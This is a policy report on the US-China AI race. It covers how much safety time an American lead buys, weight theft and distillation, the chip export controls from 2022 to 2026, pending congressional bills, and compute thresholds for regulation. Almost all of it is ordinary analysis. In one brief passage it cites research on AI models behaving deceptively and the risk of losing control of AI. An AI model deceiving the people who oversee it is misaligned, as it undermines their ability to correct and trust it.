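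Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws by itself, is an example of how such time can help. In April 2026 the company released it only to selected partners. The makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. The head start was short, however. GLM 5.3, a freely available Chinese model, built attacks on Firefox in a test.

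### Amodei and Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more military version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. He had worked on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI, which fired him that April after he raised security concerns, according to a course page at Aalborg University. He expected AI that could do any remote job by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI about a year later, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*. He thought the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. Under the heading "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety", he argued that the leader could give up part of its lead to work on control. He wanted the government to take over the leading AI developers and protect them from spies.

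In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected the government to treat AI as a security emergency, but it made commercial deals and loosened export controls instead.

Amodei wants AI companies to stay private, and relies on export controls and laws that make developers disclose more about their models. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party, and presented regulation as a way to buy time, according to Quartz. He accepts that a lead does not guarantee safety, and wrote the same year that chip controls and transparency laws "are not enough". His company, Anthropic, has also criticised both parties' policies. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic,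 argued that the Biden administration had acted too slowly to extend the American lead.

Trump and Anthropic both want the United States to stay ahead. Trump has cited the lead as a reason to avoid new rules, while Anthropic wants the lead partly because it would make rules easier to adopt.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose an American developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and stops for six months to study a new model. If the rival keeps up its pace, the American developer will still be six months ahead when it resumes. If it had started with a three-month lead, it would be three months behind.

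A developer also has to know how far ahead it is. If its lead could be anything from six to 18 months, it can't count on staying ahead after a pause of more than six months. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain, so a six-month pause would have risked losing that lead.

If rivals have been learning from the leading developer, a pause might shorten its lead by less than the length of the pause. When the leader stops releasing models, rivals have less to copy and may slow down too.

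The larger difficulty is that individual companies decide whether to pause, and they compete with each other as well as with China. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies were building models near the frontier. If one of them stopped for six months, another American company would probably overtake it long before a Chinese one did. The United States can therefore use its lead for a long pause only if all the leading American developers slow down together, by agreement or by law. The June order does not require them to, and even if they did slow down, they might not spend the extra time on safety.

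The lead must also last long enough for researchers to learn how to control superhuman AI. A one-year lead helps only a little if that takes ten years. Aschenbrenner called the problem unsolved but solvable, and warned that failure could easily be catastrophic, according to the chapter summaries in Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*. Dubach argues that later research on deceptive behaviour by AI models has weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism.

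### Stolen weights

The calculation above assumes that the rival has to build its own model, but the rival could steal one. A trillion-parameter model stored at one or two bytes per parameter takes up one or two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Suppose a developer with a 12-month lead finishes a model and holds it back for six months of safety work. If spies copy the weights in the first week, the developer immediately loses its lead in capability, however many chips the United States has, and the rival can run the same model without safeguards.

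Aschenbrenner expected American safety work to be mostly irrelevant if someone stole the model weights, and he accused the leading developers of treating security as an afterthought. Janet Egan of CNAS adds that theft becomes more attractive as models cost more to train and the American lead grows, so a policy that widens the lead also increases the incentive to steal. Egan doubts that companies can defend themselves against foreign governments without help from American intelligence, and thinks security may eventually have to be mandatory. The Action Plan and the June order call for protection against theft, but mainly through cooperation with companies.

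Chips still matter after someone steals a model, because running many copies takes a great deal of compute and training a successor takes more. A thief with a tenth as many chips could run roughly a tenth as many copies, which would limit the economic and military benefits. But a few copies might be enough to find software flaws or help design a weapon.

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It argues that chip controls would hinder this because distillation also takes compute.

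American companies may also publish their models' weights. The Action Plan encourages this so that businesses and researchers around the world will build on American technology. If a company published the weights of its best model, Chinese developers could download them the same day.

### Doubts about the premises

Critics doubt that the race is inevitable. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his story of national survival makes the dangerous race it describes more likely. The essay draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued that governments have failed to eliminate threats such as nuclear weapons because they tend to put national security before the security of humanity. Anthropic's paper contains a partial reply, which is that China launched its main programmes for chip self-sufficiency years before the American controls. This shows that China would have wanted advanced chips anyway, but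 not that it would race towards superhuman AI if the United States held back. Kannegieter (2024) questioned Aschenbrenner's assumption that human-level AI was imminent, but that objection has weakened as AI has advanced.

The premise about compute is easier to test. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States has received 7.2 times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If compute alone decided progress, China would be behind by

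ln 7.2 ÷ ln 5 = 1.2 years,

or about 15 months. Anthropic cites a study that expects an elevenfold American advantage if the government tightens its controls, and the same formula then gives 18 months, in the middle of the range Anthropic hopes for.

Anthropic estimates that the lead is "at least several months", which may well be less than 15 months. It blames smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries and distillation for keeping the lead short. But Chinese developers may also use their chips more efficiently, or devote a larger share of them to their best models. If so, closing the loopholes would lengthen the lead by less than Anthropic expects.

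Better algorithms could also make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic replies that developers need compute to run the many experiments that lead to those algorithms, and that the advantage of having more compute will grow as AI models do more of the research. This is plausible for discoveries that a company keeps secret, but once a method is public, a rival can use it without repeating the experiments.

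Whether the leader can be trusted is harder to settle. The CAISI test is evidence that DeepSeek's model was easier to misuse, but it did not measure the risk of losing control of an AI system, and an open society can produce careless companies. A large lead would also give the American government, or a few companies, power that no rival could check. Amodei recognises this danger, so his case for a lead also requires limits on the leader. He argues that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. With autonomous weapons, he worries most about too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could use force without the consent of many others.

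Some critics distrust Anthropic. They accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition, and point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps American immigration authorities track migrants. Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors even if the restrictions did nothing for safety. That is a reason to check its estimates of the American lead against independent ones, though it does not make the argument wrong.

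## The dispute over withholding chips from China or selling them

Anthropic's hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months depends on keeping most advanced chips out of China. The US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, but the policy has changed almost every year. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit each rule, officials rewrote the rules, and in 2025 Trump began to allow some sales in return for a share of the revenue. By December 2026 Congress was close to taking away some of his power to decide on these sales.

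### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rules required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded two limits, one for arithmetic and one for exchanging data with other chips. The measure of arithmetic, now called "total processing performance" (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

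312 × 16 = 4,992,

just over the limit of 4,800. BIS also restricted the machines for making advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories to make them.

Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China. They did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly, which put them under the second limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, so both chips needed a licence. It added a test of "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area) to stop companies from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries from which chips might reach China, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

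Nvidia responded to the 2023 export rules with the H20. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, about 15% of the H100's, but its memory is faster. This makes it better for inference than its TPP suggests, because a chip must repeatedly read a model's weights from memory as it generates text. The rules therefore limited China's ability to train new models more than its ability to run existing ones.

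### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which set licensing terms for the whole world. Eighteen close allies could import AI chips almost freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred from importing them. Most other countries had a cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) up to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, although companies that met security standards could bring in more. The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights, which covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

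India, Poland and Switzerland were in the capped group. Nvidia argued that the caps would send such countries to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But it did not repeal the rule, and for 18 months companies were unsure which parts still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on weights. That control would have given the government a say in where American companies kept their most capable models, though it would not have prevented theft.

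### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and orders. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump, the administration promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

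Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. The arrangement also raised little money. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, which they described as a security risk, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended that October.

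Trump made a larger concession on December 8, 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and the government would take a 25% share. The H200 has a TPP of 15,824, nearly seven times that of the H20. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory below a set speed. To get a licence, the exporter must show that American customers will still have enough supply and that the buyer screens its own users. The exporter may send China no more than half the volume it ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

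The testing also lets the government collect its share without taxing exports. The chips enter the United States as imports on their way to the laboratory, so that month's 25% tariff applies to them.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent thousands of them in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this opening. Such a rule applies at once while the agency collects comments, in this case until January 19, 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) unusually named other authors of the rule, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

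The rule requires a licence to send AI chips to a data centre abroad if the sender knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the licence requirement simply by not asking who the data centre's customers are.

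Suppose a data-centre company in Japan orders 1,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which belong to the newer Blackwell generation and have a TPP of about 36,000 each. It plans to rent 500 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Those chips have a combined TPP of

500 × 36,000 = 18 million,

so the shipment needs a licence. If the company rents out only 300, the total is 10.8 million and it does not. But if it also rents 100 to Chinese customers at a second site, and a network joins the two sites so that they share their work, the combined total is 14.4 million and the requirement applies again. The Chinese developer cannot escape the count by renting through an Irish subsidiary, because the rule looks to the headquarters of the ultimate parent company.

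The requirement also applies after the chips are sold. An owner that bought them for local customers, even second-hand, needs a licence before it gives Chinese companies more compute than the limit allows. Data centres that already provided that much have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. The firm also calls the rule's statement about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable", which is understandable given BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014.

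The rule also restricts chips by destination. BIS restored the licence requirement for the countries on its 2023 list, a requirement the diffusion rule had made uncertain. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, in which lawfully sold chips are moved to buyers who are not allowed to have them. Local companies in those five countries now need a licence for AI chips whoever their customers are, while companies headquartered in the US do not if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian bank can therefore still rent compute from an American cloud provider in Malaysia, but a Malaysian cloud provider has to wait for US approval to get the chips.

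The rule also makes it harder for foundries and packaging companies to treat an advanced chip from an unapproved designer as anything but a controlled AI chip. Otherwise, a Chinese company could order AI chips from a foreign foundry under a false description.

The limit for rented compute, 12 million TPP, equals about 760 H100s. At the utilisation assumed earlier, those chips would need ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, so a Chinese developer could not use them to train a frontier model abroad. It could, however, rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites and use them for tasks that divide easily, such as serving customers or running small experiments. As in 2023, the restriction is tighter for training than for inference.

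### The AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts

BIS can loosen its own rules, as it did for the H200, and members of both parties want Congress to limit its power to do so. They have attached several chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A weaker proposal, which would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones, did not make it into the previous year's bill.

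The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides AI chips into two classes. Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, sponsored this April version. The bill calls the more powerful class "restricted" and requires BIS to refuse every licence to send those chips to China. A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, or if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The H200 falls just below both limits, with a density of about 19, while the B200 is well above the TPP limit. Any data-centre chip that first went on sale after January 1, 2026 is also restricted if its TPP is 4,800 or more, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the A800.

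The H200 is in the less powerful class of chips, called "covered" chips. The April text cancels existing licences for these and forbids new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". After that, BIS may approve a sale only if it gives Congress 30 days' notice and certifies, among other things, that the buyer does not and will not help China's military, intelligence or surveillance, and that the sale will not harm the American advantage in total installed computing power. Read strictly, the last condition rules out almost any large sale, since every chip sold to China reduces that advantage a little.

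A U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Brian Mast offered in June, would also let Congress block a particular sale by joint resolution. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes the bill as letting Congress ban H200 sales that the executive has allowed. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, says the power is modeled on the review of foreign arms sales that has existed since 1976. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution, which needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In practice, the outright ban on restricted chips would bind a president far more than the power to block individual sales.

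The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to ban the sale of more kinds of chipmaking equipment to China. It relies mainly on foreign manufacturers' use of American technology. If the United States forbids the use of its parts and software in a machine bound for China, the manufacturer has to give up the sale or redesign the machine, even if its own government allows the sale. A third measure, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to keep track of their chips.

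The bills advanced during the summer. In July, WBIW reported that Banks had got the OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill (*Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The bills gained momentum in the autumn from revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a buyer of Nvidia chips. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to join the package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

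The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8, and the House could vote on it within days. According to Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, the bill bans exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and directs the Commerce Department to require a licence for remote access (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The MATCH Act is softer than the original but would still keep American technology out of several advanced machines that China can buy today.

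The 18-month limit is a concession. The April version of the OVERWATCH Act had no end date, although BIS could have begun revising the definitions two years after the strategy. The bill overlaps with the November rule on remote access, but BIS can withdraw a rule whenever the president wishes, while it would need Congress to change a statute.

### The case for withholding

Supporters of the controls think chips are the scarcest thing China needs for frontier AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called chips and the tools for making them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Amodei rejects the argument that selling chips helps America win by spreading its technology. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North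 Korea and boasting that an American company made the casings.

The formula from the discussion of the lead gives a sense of scale. If compute alone sets the pace and frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, each doubling of China's compute shortens the American lead by

ln 2 ÷ ln 5 = 0.43 years,

or about five months. China had roughly 10% of the world's AI compute in early 2026, equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. Huang told investors in August 2025 that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would pay for nearly 1.7 million H200s, enough to double the Chinese stock of early 2026 in a single year. The effect would be smaller by now, because the stock has grown, and the limit on volume might keep sales below that level. Still, sales on the scale Huang had in mind could use up a large part of the lead that Anthropic wants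 to protect.

Members of Congress put more weight on military uses. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" expects private companies to help the armed forces, so a chip sold to a civilian cloud provider may end up serving the military. The Senate bill requires BIS to explain how a licence would deal with this. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, says he expects advanced militaries to depend on advanced chips and does not regard the chips as ordinary exports. Democrats hold this view as firmly as Republicans. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the issue when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

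Supporters also point to the shortage of memory and packaging. Each H200 made for China uses memory and packaging that could go into a chip for an American customer, so a sale can reduce American compute as well as add to China's. The Senate bill would therefore require BIS to certify that each licence leaves enough chips and memory for American buyers.

Most of these supporters do not want to stop all exports. The same bill would let "trusted" American companies take chips to most other countries without a licence if they keep ownership of the chips, check their customers, undergo yearly audits and keep more than half of their computing power in the United States.

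### The case for selling

Huang regards the controls as a failure. In Taipei in May 2025, he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster. He often points out that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and he wants them to build on Nvidia's chips.

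That wish has a technical basis. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, software that the company has developed since 2006, and thousands of widely used AI tools depend on it. Moving a large project to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of the code, so developers seldom switch while they can get Nvidia's. If they cannot, they have to do that work, which also improves Huawei's software for everyone else. Nvidia may not win those developers back even if the controls end.

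David Sacks, the investor whom Trump made his AI adviser in 2025, applied the argument to the whole world. He measured success in the AI race by market share, and feared that if Huawei had China to itself, it would use the profits and experience to sell abroad, as it did with mobile networks. Selling China older chips would deny Huawei some of its home market while America kept the best chips. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said more bluntly in July 2025 that the aim was to sell the Chinese enough that their developers became "addicted" to American technology. That month Trump also ordered a programme to export complete American AI systems, which applies similar reasoning to other countries. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips each to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

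Nvidia also says it needs the Chinese market to pay for research. In the financial year ending in January 2025, its revenue from China was $17 billion, more than the $12.9 billion it spent on research and development. But the following year its total revenue rose by about two-thirds, to $216 billion, even though its AI chip business in China had almost stopped. For now the company can sell nearly everything it can get made, but China would matter more to its research budget if demand elsewhere fell.

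Companies and officials who favour sales disagree on how far to go. Huang wants to sell Chinese customers something close to Nvidia's best products. The administration has so far kept Blackwell chips out of China, and BIS presented the November rule as compatible with promoting worldwide adoption of American technology. The rule favours American cloud companies in the five added countries but makes it harder for local companies there to build with American chips. Those local companies are among the customers the export programme is supposed to win.

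### What each side expects to happen

Much of the dispute is over whether American chips sold in China would replace Huawei's or add to them. They would replace Huawei's only if Huawei had trouble finding buyers. SMIC's capacity and the supply of memory are currently the main limits on Huawei's production, so it can probably sell every AI chip it makes. In that case, an H200 sold to Alibaba would add to China's total. The argument for selling gets stronger if Chinese production catches up with demand, because Nvidia could then take orders from Huawei and leave it less money to invest. Under the projection of Huawei's output that Anthropic cites, that would not happen soon.

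Those who favour sales also hope that access to American chips will weaken the Chinese government's push for self-sufficiency, while their opponents expect that push to continue whatever Nvidia does. The Senate bill orders the Commerce Department to determine whether China would stop or reduce its own production if it could buy American chips. So far Beijing has acted as the opponents expect, by discouraging purchases of the H20. In December 2025, days after Trump approved the H200, Sacks himself said that China was rejecting it because it wanted independence in semiconductors. If China is turning away chips to protect its own industry, it is unlikely to abandon that industry in return for more of them. Because of these refusals, though, permission to sell has so far helped Chinese AI less than critics feared.

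These predictions matter for safety because they concern the size of the American lead and the number of chips in China. If American chips add to Huawei's without slowing China's programme, sales leave American developers less time to be careful and let Chinese users run more copies of capable models. If American chips replace Huawei's, China gains less compute from each sale and stays dependent on American suppliers. The United States could then threaten to cut off supplies, or perhaps build checks into the chips. This leverage is limited because chips already exported keep working after a cut-off, and the threat has little effect if no president is willing to carry it out.

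The two sides also disagree about how long the contest will last. China would need many years to build a chip industry that could match Nvidia and TSMC. Amodei expects AI to surpass human experts within a few years, and on that timescale a larger lead now matters more than a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. In August 2025 Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to superhuman AI had proved wrong. If progress were slow, market share and developers' habits would matter more, and controls might gain the US a few years but create a permanent rival. AI has advanced quickly since then, which makes the shorter timescale more plausible and favours withholding chips. However, the advantage lasts only as long as the controls do, and an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would end in mid-2028.

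## The view that chips are the best place to regulate AI

Export controls use chips to hold back particular countries. Some researchers want governments to use chips more broadly, to monitor and restrict dangerous AI development anywhere, including in American companies, an approach they call compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main ideas. Its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and they did not all agree on which of the measures it describes would be desirable.

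Sastry and colleagues think that regulating AI models only when companies sell or use them, as governments usually do with products, would be too late for the worst dangers. Running one copy of a model takes few chips, so anyone who steals a model or downloads its published weights can use it undetected. That single copy might do widespread harm, for instance by designing a virus that other people then make. But a developer has to gather a huge number of chips to create a frontier model.

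### Why chips are easier to control than software

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to regulate than any of these because it has four properties:

- **Detectable.** Frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, in data centres so large and power-hungry that satellites can often find them.
- **Excludable.** A seller can refuse to supply a chip to a particular buyer, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public.
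- **Quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- **Made by a concentrated supply chain.** A few companies, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, control steps that nobody else can easily take over.

The paper rates compute high on all four, and no other input high on any of them. It compares AI chips to the uranium and enrichment plants used to make nuclear weapons. Governments have monitored that uranium and those plants for decades with some success. The comparison is imperfect because a capable AI model has many more uses than enriched uranium.

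Sastry and colleagues would exempt ordinary computing from regulation. They estimate that about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end data-centre AI chip, so a rule covering those chips need not affect phones, laptops or games consoles.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Control over compute could help a government in three ways. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing advanced AI and where. For example, if sellers had to report every transfer of an AI chip to a register, officials could see which companies had enough chips to train a frontier model.

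Allocation means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot programme, has given academics computing power they could not otherwise afford. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could also subsidise compute for defensive uses such as cybersecurity, so that defences are ready before attackers have equally capable models. The CHIPS Act grants do not allocate compute, because they pay companies to make chips and the market determines who uses them.

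Enforcement means stopping people who break the rules. A cloud provider could refuse to host a large model until the customer submitted a safety audit, and cut the customer off for later violations. A more speculative proposal would add new features to chips so that they would start a very large training run only after several parties approved it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

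The same powers are open to abuse. Sastry and colleagues warn that a government could use them to suppress dissent or protect favoured companies, and that a central record of who is training what would attract spies. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a cloud provider that can enforce an export control for a government could also help a community share computing power fairly. Safeguards therefore matter as much as the technical tools, and Sastry and colleagues recommend narrow rules, court review and controls only for harms too large to put right afterwards.

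### Reports and customer checks

Some of these measures work with existing chips. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government before they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s, had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order also directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report those who rented enough compute to train a model with 10^26 operations. Commerce proposed detailed rules in 2024 but had not finished them when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

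Customer checks are modelled on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. Before renting out a large number of chips, the provider confirms who the customer is and who ultimately owns it. The provider can then use its billing records to estimate how much computation the customer has done. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, training a 10^26 model takes about 69 million hours of H100 time. A customer who has bought one million hours can have run only about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, so the provider can rule out a frontier training run without looking at the customer's data or code. Network traffic can also help distinguish training from inference, since a model that serves the public constantly exchanges data with its users.

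Such a rule would affect few customers. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that enough cloud compute to train a model with 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, though the prices and utilisation they assumed imply a cost closer to $500 million.

The checks have gaps. A customer could split a job between several providers so that none sees all of it, though this would slow training and a regulator could combine the providers' reports. Companies such as Google train on their own chips and have no provider to check them, which is why the 2023 order also put duties on developers.

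The remaining customer checks are mainly in export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone from China or another arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The January rule on H200 sales requires exporters to give the Bureau a list of remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or owned by companies there.

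These rules depend much more on a customer's nationality than on what the customer is building. A data centre abroad needs a licence to provide 800 H100s to a Chinese company for almost any purpose, while no federal rule requires an American company to report a training run on 100,000. The rules may help to preserve the American lead, but they give the government little information about the risks of American models.

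### Training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a model falls under special legal duties. Lawmakers like it because a developer can calculate the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The main American and European rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
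| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force for these models since August 2025 |
| California | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 10^26 | Similar to California | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10^26 | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit | Signed in July 2026, not yet in force |

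All three state laws put heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). KPMG notes that the audits Illinois requires apply only to these developers. New York's law was more distinctive until amendments signed in March brought it close to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

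The EU threshold is ten times lower, and it is more flexible. A developer above it can argue that its model does not pose a serious risk, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a dangerous model below it. California's threshold is fixed unless lawmakers change it, although a state agency must recommend updates every year from 2027.

The states have adopted the threshold but not the requirement that cloud providers and cluster owners report information that would help regulators check which models meet it. Regulators therefore largely depend on developers to count their own compute honestly. Outsiders cannot easily correct those counts, since independent estimates can be wrong by a factor of three even for well-documented models.

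The federal government may also overrule the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticised as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, even as the states have converged on published safety frameworks.

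Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, rejected the basic idea in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often outperform older large ones, and better data or access to tools can improve a model with little extra training. A fixed threshold could therefore burden a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. Hooker recommended that any thresholds governments do use change over time and be combined with other measures of risk.

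Heim and Koessler had already given a partial answer in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which treats a compute threshold as a first filter. Models above the threshold get a closer look, and regulators then use tests of what each model can do to decide how to regulate it. This answers the complaint about harmless large models, because testing can clear them, but it does not help with dangerous small models that fall below the threshold.

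A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as developers spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A regulator may struggle to examine so many. Lawmakers could instead set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run. Based on the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, that would now be 9.4 × 10^25 operations, close to the state threshold, but it would rise as the largest runs grew.

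### When the same capability needs less compute

A rising threshold would make Hooker's other problem worse, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere put the reduction at about threefold a year, which is roughly a halving every eight months. Two years contain three such halvings, so a later developer could match a 10^26 model with

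10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

That is about an eighth of the state threshold but still just above the European one. The developer would need about 4,000 H100-class chips for 90 days instead of 32,000.

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, shows that this rate is realistic. It uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4, released 21 months earlier. V3 needed a sixth as much compute and was the better model, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have halved at least once every eight months.

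More recent work suggests faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then looked at families of Llama models, which Meta had trained in several sizes by the same method, to see how much capability extra compute adds by itself. The slope was 0.168 units of capability for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Better methods added another 0.297 units a year at the frontier, which is worth as much as multiplying compute by

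e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

If the number of operations needed to match a given model falls sixfold each year, matching the 10^26 model after two years would take 10^26 ÷ 6^2, or 2.8 × 10^24 operations. That is well below the European threshold, and about 900 chips could perform them in 90 days.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave different slopes, so the range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of two to six, while *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper, cites estimates from three to 60. If the reduction were sixtyfold a year, nine chips would be enough after two years. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, so a company that copies a leading model may need even less compute than these figures suggest.

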